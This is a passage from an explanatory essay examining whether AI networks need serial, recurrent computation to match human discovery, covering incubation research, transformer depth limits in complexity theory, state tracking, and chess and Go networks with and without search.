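Producing more ideas doesn't always help either. When 595 people did four tasks of this kind, later ideas were again more original, but people who gave fewer ideas tended to give better ones, whether early or late in the list.

Hayes cites a review in which Mansfield and Busse found essentially no evidence that scores on divergent-thinking tests, such as listing uses for a brick, are related to creative performance in science.

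### Hypotheses and experiments

Klahr and Dunbar's *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning* (1988) is the laboratory work closest to scientific discovery. They taught people to program a toy robot and then asked them to find out what one unexplained key, "repeat", did. The number typed after it sets how many of the latest instructions the robot will repeat once, but people tend to assume it sets how many times the robot repeats something.

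In the first study, 20 adults proposed rules, wrote test programs and watched what the robot did. Some found new hypotheses by searching their memories, and others by generalising from the results of earlier experiments. In the second, people had to think of possible rules before they could run any experiments. Klahr and Dunbar report that those who didn't think of the right rule at that stage found it only by generalising from what the robot did in their later experiments. They conclude that scientific reasoning is a search through two spaces, one of hypotheses and one of experiments, and that each search guides the other. *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery* (Schunn and Klahr, 1995) adds two more spaces, one of ways to represent the data and one of kinds of experiment.

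This is the clearest evidence here for adaptive search. On a task of this kind, 95% of adults succeeded and 90% of children failed. The children stuck with their first way of framing the problem and didn't check new hypotheses against earlier results, so they gained little from iterating.

The same experiments show that the need for iteration depends on prior knowledge. Someone who already had the right rule in memory could propose it without running a test. Those who did need tests had to iterate by trying their ideas on the robot, because no amount of extra thinking would have told them what the key did. Some steps in a discovery are therefore observations, which no architecture can supply by itself.

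### Sudden insight and taking a break

Poincaré's insight on the omnibus doesn't look like one step in a long chain of reasoning. Psychologists disagree about how such insights happen. Kiyokawa and Dienes, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Verbal Overshadowing Effect on Insight Problem Solving*, report that some think insight relies on special processes outside awareness, while others think it uses the same processes as ordinary problem solving and that only the end feels different.

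Poincaré thought that his unconscious mind kept forming combinations of ideas after he stopped working on a problem, and passed only the promising ones to his awareness. If he was right, sudden insight is the result of a long search. But he could not observe that search, and an idea can also arrive because the person has stopped doing something unhelpful.

Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by studying incubation, which means setting a problem aside and coming back to it. Sio and Ormerod's meta-analysis, *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (2009), found that breaks help, and help more after a longer period of preparation. Breaks helped more on tasks that require many ideas than on puzzles with a single insight. Filling the break with demanding work reduced the benefit, but light work was better than rest for verbal insight puzzles.

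Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, repeated the analysis with 195 results from 52 studies. They found that taking a break improved performance by an average of 0.393 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.253 to 0.533), which means the average person who takes a break does better than about 65% of those who don't. But in their data the effect didn't depend on how demanding the break was, which conflicts with the earlier result.

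The disagreement matters because a demanding break should interfere with any work on the problem that competes for attention. If the break only helps people forget a bad approach, they benefit without any extra steps of reasoning. Hayes raises a more basic problem, taken from Ericsson and Simon, that experimenters can't be sure people obey an instruction to stop thinking about a puzzle. He also went back to the testimony behind the original theory of incubation and found many creative acts that ran from beginning to end without a pause. Incubation is probably real, but it is weak evidence for a long hidden search.

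### Search by many people

Poincaré's insight connected ideas that other people had developed. Elliptic functions were decades old, and Lobachevsky and Bolyai had published non-Euclidean geometry about fifty years earlier. Darwin got a crucial part of his theory from a forty-year-old book by Malthus. Alfred Russel Wallace later arrived at natural selection independently, also with Malthus in mind.

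Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, argue that innovation normally comes from societies acting as collective brains, rather than from a talented few whose inventions pass to everyone else. In their view, people learn from each other, and innovations come from lucky accidents, new combinations of existing ideas and small improvements. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What makes us smart*, extend this to legal, political and scientific institutions, which they say can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds" by shaping how people think together.

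On this view, the chain of work behind an achievement is longer, and each individual's part in it is shorter. Some of the collective work is parallel, as when Darwin and Wallace worked separately on the same problem. Some is serial over generations, since nobody could have connected Fuchsian functions with non-Euclidean geometry before someone invented the geometry. Each person inherits most of the chain through teaching and books, then adds a few links.

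This weakens premise 1 as an argument against a single machine. If a discovery took two centuries of dependent steps, an AI system that starts from the written record doesn't have to repeat them, just as Poincaré didn't. It also means that the longest loops in human thought already run through language, because one person's conclusions reach the next as words and symbols. These loops were slow, and much of what each thinker knew was never passed on this way, but they were enough for mathematics to advance from Euclid to Poincaré.

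### A hundred steps in the brain

The number of steps a person's brain can take in a row depends on how fast its neurons work. In 1982 Feldman and Ballard, who were developing models of the mind made of many simple connected units, pointed out that fast mental acts leave time for relatively few steps. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, and a person can recognise a picture in about half a second. At 5 milliseconds per step, that allows about 100 steps in a row. *Computing with structured connectionist networks* contrasts this with AI programs of the time, which needed millions of steps and were still less general. The brain must therefore do much of the work in parallel.

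Even within those hundred steps, the brain seems to use loops. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream’s execution*, showed monkeys images that primates recognise easily but feedforward networks get wrong, and recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. A usable answer appeared there about 30 milliseconds later for these images than for images that both monkeys and networks handled well. When used to predict the neurons' activity, the networks accounted for about 50% of the variance in the first part of the response, but less than 20% between 150 and 200 milliseconds, when many of the answers emerged.

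So feedback matters for recognising difficult images, but it may not be the only way to do it. Kar and colleagues found that much deeper feedforward networks and shallower networks with loops both predicted the late responses better than ordinary feedforward networks did. They suggest that extra layers and recurrence may be partly interchangeable here, which is quite plausible over a few dozen neural steps.

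At 200 steps a second, Poincaré could have taken up to 11 to 22 million consecutive steps in his 15 to 30 hours at the table. No brain has a chain of separate neurons that long, so he must have used the same neurons repeatedly, and human thought on this scale is certainly recurrent. But the number of steps that had to follow one another could be far smaller, since he spent much of the time on combinations that led nowhere and could have tried many of them in any order.

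A rough conversion lets us compare these numbers with the bounds on serial depth that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated for Google's Gemma 3 models. If a neuron weights 10,000 inputs, adds them in pairs and applies a threshold, it performs about 16 elementary operations in a row. A half-second act then takes about 1,600 serial operations, below the bound of 4,490 for one pass through the smallest model. Fifteen hours of work takes about 170 million, far above the bound of 11,662 for the largest. Real neurons do more than this, but the comparison suggests that one pass has enough serial depth for a half-second act. Fifteen hours of work would fit only if nearly all of its steps could run in parallel or be skipped by someone who already knew enough.

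## What a network with a fixed number of layers can compute

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources they need, studies which long computations can run largely in parallel. It provides the most exact version of premise 4, but the relevant results depend partly on unproven conjectures.

### TC⁰, NC¹ and P

Complexity theorists ask how the resources a problem needs grow with n, the length of the input. Three of their classes matter here.

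- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Each step may depend on the one before.
- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of two-input logic gates can solve with a depth proportional to log₂ n. A circuit for a million inputs is only about twice as deep as one for a thousand.
- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with the same depth however long the input is. The number of gates may grow as a fixed power of n. The circuits use threshold gates, which take any number of inputs and check whether at least k of them are on. Such gates can count, so adding up n numbers is in TC⁰.

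Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, and every problem in NC¹ is also in P. Most complexity theorists believe that the three classes differ, but nobody has proved unconditionally that even one problem in P lies outside TC⁰ (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024, *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*).

### The limit on transformers

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. The main operation in a layer is a weighted sum over all the positions in the text, and a threshold circuit can compute such a sum in a fixed depth. A fixed number of layers therefore adds up to a fixed depth. The proof makes four assumptions:

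- The number of layers stays the same however long the text is.
- Each number inside the network has at most c·log₂ n bits, where c is a constant. For a text of a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20.
- The small feedforward networks inside the layers need an amount of memory that grows no faster than their input.
- The network answers in one pass. A model that reads its own earlier output, as in a chain of thought, falls outside the proof.

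One short procedure must also be able to write out the circuit for every input length, a requirement called uniformity. Without it, each length could have an unrelated circuit, and such collections of circuits can "solve" problems that no algorithm can.

The assumption about precision matters because earlier proofs used infinitely precise numbers to show that transformers can compute anything a computer can. Real models use 16 or 32 bits per number. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) extends the bound to precision far beyond what anyone could use in practice, so the assumption isn't a serious weakness.

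The theorem does not depend on any conjecture, but using it to conclude that a transformer cannot solve a particular problem relies on the conjecture that the problem lies outside TC⁰. Such conclusions also apply only to exact answers on long enough inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal say that transformers may easily solve the same problems when inputs are short.

### Five cups

Suppose someone puts five cups in a row and makes n swaps of two cups each. Following the cups swap by swap takes n steps, each depending on the one before, but a group of people working together can do it faster.

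A sequence of four swaps might exchange positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4, then 1 and 2. One person can combine the first two swaps while another combines the last two, and a third can then combine their results.

| A cup that starts in position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| moves, in swaps 1 and 2, to | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| moves, in swaps 3 and 4, to | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
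| moves, in all four swaps, to | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The second person didn't need to know where the cups were after the first two swaps. Each summary is only five numbers, however many swaps it covers. The summaries can be combined in pairs, just as numbers can be added in pairs, so 1,024 swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20.

So the task is much less serial than it looks, but the number of rounds still grows with n. In 1989 David Barrington proved that tracking five objects is NC¹-complete, meaning every problem in NC¹ converts easily into this one. If circuits of some fixed depth and feasible size could track five objects for every n, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Theorists don't believe the two classes are the same, so they don't believe any fixed number of transformer layers is enough for every n.

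A fixed depth is enough to track four shuffled cups. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) restates the theorem behind this, which covers the groups mathematicians call solvable. Roughly, shuffling four cups, unlike shuffling five, breaks down into a few stages of counting, which threshold gates can do.

Merrill and colleagues show that the cup problem is part of more familiar tasks, such as following variables through a Python program or working out who holds which coin after a series of trades. It is also part of following a chess game, at least when the record gives only each move's starting and ending squares. Standard chess notation may make the task easier, so the difficulty of tracking a state can depend on the notation.

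### Depth that grows slowly

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer can track the cups, or any other system with a fixed number of states, if it has

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers,

where the brackets mean rounding up. That is 45 layers for 1,024 swaps and 85 for a million. In another version of the proof, the network repeats one block of eight layers, so the same weights work for any length.

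The formula also gives the longest input that a given number of layers can handle. Merrill and Sabharwal put it at 107 events for a model with 32 layers and 440,000 for one with 80, which is the depth of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. (Rounding up as the formula requires lowers these figures to 64 and 262,144.)

They also proved a similar result for determining whether a path connects two points in a graph, a problem that resembles following a chain of logical inferences. Once the model has computed which points are within four steps of each other, it can compute which are within eight in one round, because any path of up to eight steps has a midpoint within four steps of both ends. For n points this takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, so 32 layers can handle 128 points and 80 layers can handle 2.1 billion. But the construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, about two million for 128 points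 and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion, so only the 128-point result is relevant in practice.

A wider network is a poor substitute for a deeper one. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer stays in TC⁰ if its depth is fixed and its width grows only as a power of n. If the conjecture is right, the width of a fixed-depth network that tracks the cups must therefore grow faster than any power of n.

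They then trained ordinary transformers on 100 million sequences of moves, where each move was one of the 60 even rearrangements of five objects. For each size of network they recorded the longest sequence, n, on which it was still at least 95% accurate. For networks with 6 to 24 layers, d, and for six-layer networks with widths, w, from 128 to 1,024, they found

d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8 and n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7.

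Under the first formula, 24 layers can follow about 310 moves. Under the second, doubling the width adds only about seven moves, so a six-layer network would need a width in the hundreds of trillions to follow 310. That figure extrapolates far beyond the widths tested, but it shows how much width is needed to make up for missing layers. The measured 4.8 layers per doubling of the number of moves is also close to the 4 in the proof, so training can find a solution about as efficient as the pairing method. However, the formulas describe the best of several runs at each size, so they show what training can achieve but not how reliably.

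### Evaluating a circuit

Other problems seem to have no such shortcut. In circuit evaluation, the task is to find the output of a circuit of n logic gates, given a description of the circuit and the values on its input wires. The obvious method is to work through the gates in order.

Pairing doesn't help much with the circuit. Someone who takes the second half doesn't know the values on the wires that enter it, so they have to prepare an answer for every combination. If 50 wires cross from one half to the other, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵. Short summaries worked for the cups because five cups have only 120 possible arrangements.

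Circuit evaluation is P-complete, so a fast parallel method for it would give one for every problem in P. Merrill and Sabharwal note that, unless such a method exists, a transformer cannot evaluate arbitrary circuits even if its depth grows as a fixed power of log n. Predicting the cells of Rule 110, the cellular automaton in the earlier example, is also P-complete, so the same limit applies.

| Task | Dependent rounds in a good general method | Class |
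|---|---|---|
| Is a light on after 1,024 presses or non-presses of its switch? | A fixed number | TC⁰ |
| Where are five cups after 1,024 swaps? | 10 | NC¹-complete |
| Does a path connect two of 1,024 points? | 10 | Between NC¹ and P |
| What does a circuit of 1,024 gates output? | Up to 1,024 | P-complete |

In Poincaré's 15 hours at the table, his brain had time for about 11 million consecutive steps. If those steps combined like cup swaps, a forward pass through about 101 layers would be enough to reproduce them. If they resembled a circuit in which each gate feeds the next, it would take millions of layers. The circuit seems the better comparison, because a mathematician carries far more from one thought to the next than one of 120 arrangements of the cups. But nobody has shown that mathematical thought belongs in either category.

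### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues think many important tasks are more like the circuit problem than the cup problem. They call a problem inherently serial if no circuit of feasible size can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of log n. The cup problem is not serial in this sense. Their Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that the inherently serial problems include cellular automata, the mechanics of many interacting bodies, sequential decisions and mathematical question answering, so more parallel computation alone won't be enough to solve them.

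The evidence for these four cases is uneven. The claims about cellular automata and mechanics are theorems that rely on the conjecture that P contains inherently serial problems. For example, perfectly elastic billiard balls can simulate any computer, so predicting exactly where they end up is as hard as predicting what a program will do. Liu and colleagues also prove that in some specially constructed decision problems, even choosing an approximately optimal action is inherently serial.

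The argument that mathematical question answering is inherently serial is weaker. Liu and colleagues observe that solving a school word problem means working through a graph of arithmetic steps, which resembles circuit evaluation. But a school problem has only a handful of steps, so theorems about arbitrarily large graphs have little bearing on it. Liu and colleagues later list mathematical question answering among the tasks that transformers are "provably incapable" of solving in general, although in the same paper they only hypothesize that the task is serial.

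They also cite other researchers' measurements. In one experiment on controlling a simulated humanoid, a network with eight layers of 256 units did better than one with four layers of 4,096. In another, on mathematics benchmarks, longer chains of reasoning did better than majority votes over several shorter ones that used the same number of tokens. These results fit the hypothesis, but they come from particular networks and token budgets, so they can't show that no parallel method would work.

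Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on diffusion models, which generate an image or a text by starting from noise and removing it over many passes. If the network that removes the noise is in TC⁰, the whole model can solve only problems in TC⁰, however many passes it makes. The theorem assumes that the network is well trained and that the complexity of the output doesn't grow with the input. Under those assumptions, the model gets close to its final answer after a limited number of passes, and further passes only refine it. So a system can loop many times without gaining much serial depth, and premise 4 requires loops in which later passes compute something new.

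Liu and colleagues also restrict the hypothesis to problems in P, because the main obstacle to solving harder problems is the exponential amount of computation they need, whether serial or parallel. Finding a proof of a given length is probably one of these harder problems, since the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length. Extra depth helps with such a search only if early attempts narrow down later ones, as with the ten-dial lock. For creative work, the hypothesis therefore supports premise 4 better for working out an idea's consequences than for finding the idea.

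### Recurrence-completeness

Keiblinger (2025), in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, argues that AI agents working over long periods can't do without serial computation. A network is recurrence-complete if it can compute any rule of the form

hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, …, hₜ₋ₖ, xₜ),

where hₜ is the state after step t and xₜ is the new input. Keiblinger's central claim is that no network that handles all the steps in parallel, either when it runs or when it trains, can be recurrence-complete.

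The proof, which Keiblinger quotes from earlier work, depends on confusing how a quantity is defined with how a machine has to compute it. According to the proof, if a network could compute hₜ₊₁ at the same time as hₜ, then hₜ₊₁ would not need hₜ, and the rule would not have been recurrent. But the arrangement of the cups after 700 swaps depends on the arrangement after 699, and the pairing method can still find it without first finding the earlier one. The claim is probably true for arbitrary rules, because they include circuit evaluation, but then it rests on the same unproved conjecture as the other limits and doesn't follow from the definition alone.

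Keiblinger also conjectures that each network has a critical length, proportional to its number of layers, beyond which it can no longer track the state. To test this, Keiblinger generated short programs whose jumps only go forwards, and trained networks to predict which of two ways each program would end. Guessing would be right about half the time. The table gives the best accuracy on new programs for a transformer, a newer design called Mamba, and a one-layer LSTM, which is a classic recurrent network.

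| Network | Up to 4 labelled blocks | Up to 8 | Up to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, up to 8 layers | 82% | 68% | not tested |
| Mamba, up to 16 layers | 98% | 95% | 88% |
| LSTM, 1 layer | 96% | 97% | 95% |

The LSTM's accuracy fell much less as the programs got longer. But a shortage of layers probably doesn't explain why the transformers did badly even on the shortest programs. The six-layer transformer got nearly all of its training programs right but only 82% of the new ones, and the eight-layer one did worse on both. They seem to have failed to learn the general rule, which is a problem with training rather than with what the network could compute.

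A second experiment separates the two explanations somewhat better. A network had to track a position in a fixed maze without being told whether some of the moves had succeeded. With up to 64 moves of unknown outcome, transformers with one, two, three and four layers scored 46%, 65%, 75% and 83%, and a one-layer LSTM scored 94%. Each extra layer helped, as the conjecture predicts, but nobody tested whether a transformer with a few more layers would have matched the LSTM.

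### Recurrent designs that share the limit

Mamba belongs to a family called state-space models. These read a text token by token and update a vector h as they go:

hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ,

where xᵢ is the new input and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are tables of numbers. This looks like recurrence across time. But the update only multiplies and adds, so the equation expands into one long sum, and a computer can work out the sums for all positions at once. That is why such models train quickly.

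Merrill and colleagues proved that what makes these models fast also limits what they can compute. In S4, an early model of this kind, the table A is the same at every step. In Mamba it changes, but all the numbers off its diagonal are zero. In both cases TC⁰ circuits can compute the products that the sums need, so these models have the same limit as transformers. If the usual conjecture is true, they can't track five cups for every n. In experiments, S4, Mamba and transformers all needed more layers for longer sequences, while an ordinary recurrent network needed only one. Transformers needed at least as many layers as S4 and Mamba, and often more, which is consistent with Mamba's better scores in Keiblinger's test.

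The same experiments suggest that training achieves less than TC⁰ allows. All three designs also needed extra layers for a solvable group of the same size, although fixed-depth circuits can handle it.

Merrill and Sabharwal speculated in 2022 that every design as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits, but the trade-off is less strict than that might suggest. When Merrill and colleagues let the whole table A depend on the input, the model learned to track five objects with one layer. It can still train largely in parallel, because tables can be combined in pairs, as swaps can.

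A recurrent network also needs enough numerical precision to solve every problem in P. According to *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026), recurrent networks with a non-linear update can solve P-complete problems if the precision of their numbers grows as a power of the input length n. If it grows only as log n, they can solve only problems that a computer can solve with very little memory. A network that loops for long enough can therefore still fail because it has too little room to store its intermediate results.

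### How tracking a state uses up layers

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes how this limit affects a transformer that updates its picture of a situation with each new sentence. Each layer can use only results from the layers below it, so if layer 6 computes the current state, the next update can use it only in layer 7 or above. The update after that has to happen in layer 8 or above, and eventually the model runs out of layers.

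One of their examples is a story about a man who takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, first interpreted "bank" as a river bank. When asked whether he would find a cash machine there, its answer was that this was highly likely. In an earlier experiment on another Google model, Gemma 2, Lepori and colleagues had found that the shallow layers represented a mixture of the two meanings of "bank", while the deep layers represented the river meaning. The shallow layers at later words couldn't use the result from the deep layers.

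The upward movement follows from the wiring of a transformer if the model makes its updates one at a time. The cups example shows that a model doesn't always have to update this way. Mozer and colleagues accept this, but object that the log-depth proof shows only that a solution exists, not that a network can learn it. Merrill and Sabharwal's paper, which contains the proof, also reports training experiments that partly answer this objection. However, those networks practised a single task 100 million times, while a language model has to learn such skills from ordinary text.

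Mozer and colleagues also explain why the limit does so little harm in practice. A transformer can look back at the whole text, so it can often retrieve a fact when needed instead of keeping a running record. It can also track two characters separately, so an update to one doesn't use up layers for the other. They say newer models make the mistake about the bank much less often. They agree that written reasoning gets round the depth limit, but in their opinion it is wasteful for things that people keep track of without thinking, and research should move to recurrence inside the network.

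### Unrolling the loop

These impossibility results apply to networks that must handle inputs of every length, which no scientist ever has to do. For any fixed length, an engineer can turn a recurrent network into a feedforward one by copying it once for each step and connecting each copy to the next, as in the 100-layer network for Rule 110. Mozer and colleagues illustrate this with a diagram from the 1980s, in which a loop of three neurons becomes a stack of layers that computes the same thing. The method works for any computation with a known maximum number of steps. A human lifetime has such a maximum, so if a computation can reproduce human thought at all, some feedforward network can reproduce a lifetime of it.

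This reply defeats premise 4 as a claim about what is possible in principle. It leaves three practical problems.

The unrolled network may be far too large. If each step needs a layer with 100 million weights, a loop of a million steps still has only 100 million weights, but the unrolled version has 10¹⁴. Both do the same arithmetic, but the unrolled version has far more weights to store and learn. All its layers could share the same weights, but the network would then effectively be a loop. This is hardly a problem for tasks like the cups, since 85 layers can handle a million swaps.

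Training is also harder, because each layer has to learn the same rule separately, from examples that happen to use it at that depth. But Liu and colleagues point out that long loops in recurrent networks can make the signals that adjust the weights unstable. Recurrent networks are also slow to train, because their steps can't run at the same time. Keiblinger's recurrent model took 20 minutes for a single training step on sequences of 1,024 screens. Slow training is an important reason companies chose transformers, and a design that is better in theory may do worse with the same budget.

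There is also no reason to expect the unrolled network to work on problems longer than the ones it was built or trained for. Experiments suggest that trained transformers have this weakness even at lengths where they have enough layers. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that transformers learned largely separate solutions for each length of a task like the cups, and that Mamba did so to a lesser extent. Recurrence can help a great deal. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) reports that a model with loops got the final arrangement right 97.3% of the time in tests with 256 swaps of five objects. An ordinary transformer got it right 0.85% of the time, about the same as guessing among the 120 possible arrangements.

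But when each move could be any rearrangement of the five objects instead of a simple swap, every model in that study scored around 1% at the same length. Results also depend on how a recurrent model is trained. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes a two-layer model that feeds its internal results back into itself. When trained step by step, the model solved the cup problem at every length in its training range, but when it learned from a teacher network instead, it failed beyond that range despite having the same loop. A loop lets a network continue past the lengths it was trained on, but training still has to find a rule that works at those longer lengths. This matters for original work because a discovery may need a longer chain of reasoning than any in the training data.

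## Whether a trained network can replace search at the time of use

Unrolling a long search into layers could take an impractically large network. But a network trained on enough solved problems may learn to give the answer a search would have found, without copying the search itself. Board games are the cleanest test of this idea because the same network can play with or without a search program, and ratings show how much strength it loses without one.

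### Two ways to find a good answer

Direct optimisation means computing a good answer to a new problem at the time of use, by comparing options against an objective. If s is the situation, a is a possible action and U(s, a) measures how good that action is, a direct optimiser computes

a* = argmax U(s, a),

which is the action with the highest value of U. It starts afresh for every new s.

Amortised optimisation means learning in advance a function from problems to good answers. The training data are solved cases, each a situation s paired with its best action a*. Training adjusts the weights of a function f to bring f(s) as close as possible to a* on average. Answering a new problem then takes one evaluation of f.

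To amortise computation is to spread it over many uses. Suppose a search takes 1,000 units of computation per problem, one evaluation of the trained function f takes 1 unit, and producing the solved cases and training f on them takes 10 million. After about 10,000 problems, training and using f takes less total computation than searching each time. For a single problem, search takes far less.

Chatbot developers can have the model write 100 answers, score them and keep the best, or they can use the scores to train the model so that its first answer is usually good. The first method is direct optimisation, but it needs no recurrence between answers because none of them depends on another.

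Beren Millidge drew this distinction in the Conjecture post where he called powerful direct optimisation inside current networks "quite challenging". He notes that nearly all of today's machine learning is amortised, and that the best planning systems combine the two methods, using a network to propose promising moves and a search to examine them. He expects AGI to combine them too and to rely mostly on amortisation, though he says he is highly uncertain.

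One commenter objected that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimiser needs, and that there are so many possible feedforward networks that some may contain one. The commenter is clearly right about short, wide searches, since a network can score ten options side by side in its early layers and pick the highest in its later ones. The limits on depth apply to long searches in which each step depends on the last. The commenter also argued that language models imitate goal-directed people so well that they probably do something close to search inside a forward pass. Another reader replied that learned rules of thumb could produce the same behaviour without search. Researchers can't settle that dispute from behaviour alone, so they have to look inside the networks.

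### Go and Hex

The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Google DeepMind (2017) reported that the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion. Given a board position, its network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. During training, a tree search used these outputs to look ahead and choose a better move than the network would have chosen alone. The network was then trained to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game. The improved network made the search stronger, which produced better training examples for the next round.

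AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of about 5,185 with search, and its network alone had about 3,055. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, and one rated 400 points above about 91%. With a gap of about 2,130 points, the network alone should score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. The network was still a strong player, but even after training, much of the program's strength depended on search during play.

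That result is from 2017 and covers one network after one training run. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how training trades off against search at different computing budgets. He used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens to connect their own two sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks of different sizes by AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and varied how much search they used in play. On the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training computation cut the computation needed during play about fifteenfold for the same playing strength, down to a minimum of a single evaluation.

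At that rate, training for about 360 times as long, or with a correspondingly larger network, could cut the computation per move by a factor of 1,000. Jones had thought of play as needing much less computation than training, so he was surprised that computation in one could so easily replace computation in the other. On reflection, he saw the key difference as being that a search has to handle only the position on the board, while training has to prepare for every position that might arise.

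Jones's result is the best evidence that a trained network can replace search at the time of use with a reasonable amount of training computation, but 9×9 Hex is small enough that a program can play it perfectly. The training computation needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold with each step up in board size. If that continued to 19×19, the size of a Go board, perfect play would take about 280 million times as much training computation as on 9×9. All his networks also learned from games in which a search of 64 positions chose each move, so his method still used search during training.

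### Chess without a search program

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took the solved examples from a separate program, Stockfish 16, which was then the strongest chess engine. They downloaded 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish search for 50 milliseconds from each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and would have taken about 24 years without parallel computing. They then trained transformers to predict the estimate from the position and the move.

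The largest network had 16 layers and 270 million weights. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for every legal move, typically about 30 times, and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. The program compares options, but no run depends on another, so the serial depth is hardly more than that of one pass.

The network solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33% of their starting positions were in its training data, so memorisation can't explain the result. In blitz games against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. In a tournament against other programs, it reached only 2,299. Stockfish, limited to the same 50 milliseconds per move it had used to generate the training data, reached 2,711, so it should score about 91% against the network.

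Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) think in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that calling these networks "grandmaster" goes beyond the evidence. Online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings for players of equal strength, and nobody has tested these networks at the slow time controls that would settle the question. The only recorded games against a person outside online blitz seem to be the five in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). In those games, a network from the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, using one pass per move, won 5–0 against a player rated above 2,100.

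Leela follows AlphaZero's design, so its networks can also play with or without search. The table compares tournament ratings for three ways of using a network. In a 400-simulation search, the program follows 400 lines of play, using the results of earlier lines to choose later ones.

| Network | One pass | One pass per legal move | 400-simulation search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
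| Leela, older network | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates | not rated | 2,299 | not rated |
| Leela, Chessformer network | 2,374 | 2,466 | not rated |

The ratings in the first three rows come from Ruoss and colleagues' tournament. Those in the last row come from a separate tournament that Monroe, Eilender and colleagues ran for *Chessformer* (2026). They set its scale by fixing the Stockfish-trained transformer's rating at the same 2,299.

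Comparing all the legal moves once adds 92 to 215 points over a single pass. For AlphaZero and the older Leela network, a search that builds on its own results adds another 440 to 478 points with the same network, which is more than the single comparison added.

Networks are improving, however, and the Chessformer network without search now has about the same rating as AlphaZero with 400 simulations. Better training and a better architecture have therefore replaced a search of that size, at least in comparison with an older program. Monroe and colleagues still relied on search for the training data, using games in which an earlier Leela network examined 600 positions for every move. When they put the new network into the full engine, the engine also gained more than 100 points. A better network strengthens players with and without search, so the player with search can stay ahead. *How Reasoning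 Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings for two engines, Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela at 3,444 on a different scale, and both use search.

### Where a single pass goes wrong

Some of the failures that Ruoss and colleagues report have little to do with search. Their network took in only the current position, so it couldn't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. When it was winning easily, it could also switch between plans without finishing the game. The training data gave every forced mate a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or ten, so the network wasn't trained to prefer the shorter one. Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions, so the rating of 2,895 didn't come entirely from play without search.

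The network also made occasional tactical mistakes, which are more directly relevant to premise 4. Miłosz and colleagues tested the Chessformer network on positions with a forced mate in one to five moves. It used one pass per move and had to find a mating move every time.

| Forced mate in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

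Longer mates are harder partly because the network must find more correct moves. The right first move in a mate in five leaves a mate in four. If that is about as hard as other mates in four, the network finds the first move in roughly 75% of mates in five (58.0 ÷ 77.2). The same calculation gives 83% for mates in four and 94% for mates in three. Accuracy on a single move therefore falls as the necessary line gets longer, as expected from premise 4, but only gradually. Even in a mate in five, which takes nine moves counting the opponent's replies, one pass usually finds the right first move.

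More layers might help. Ruoss and colleagues compared smaller networks with 2 to 32 layers. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, lower with four, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. They conclude that the benefit of depth levels off at about 16 layers. But they kept the total number of weights the same, so the deeper networks were also narrower, and we can't tell from this experiment how a 32-layer network of full width would perform.

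### Look-ahead inside the network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked inside a Leela network for signs that it considers future moves. The network has 15 layers and about 109 million weights, and treats each of the 64 squares like a position in a text. They guessed that it would store information about a future move on the squares where that move starts and ends.

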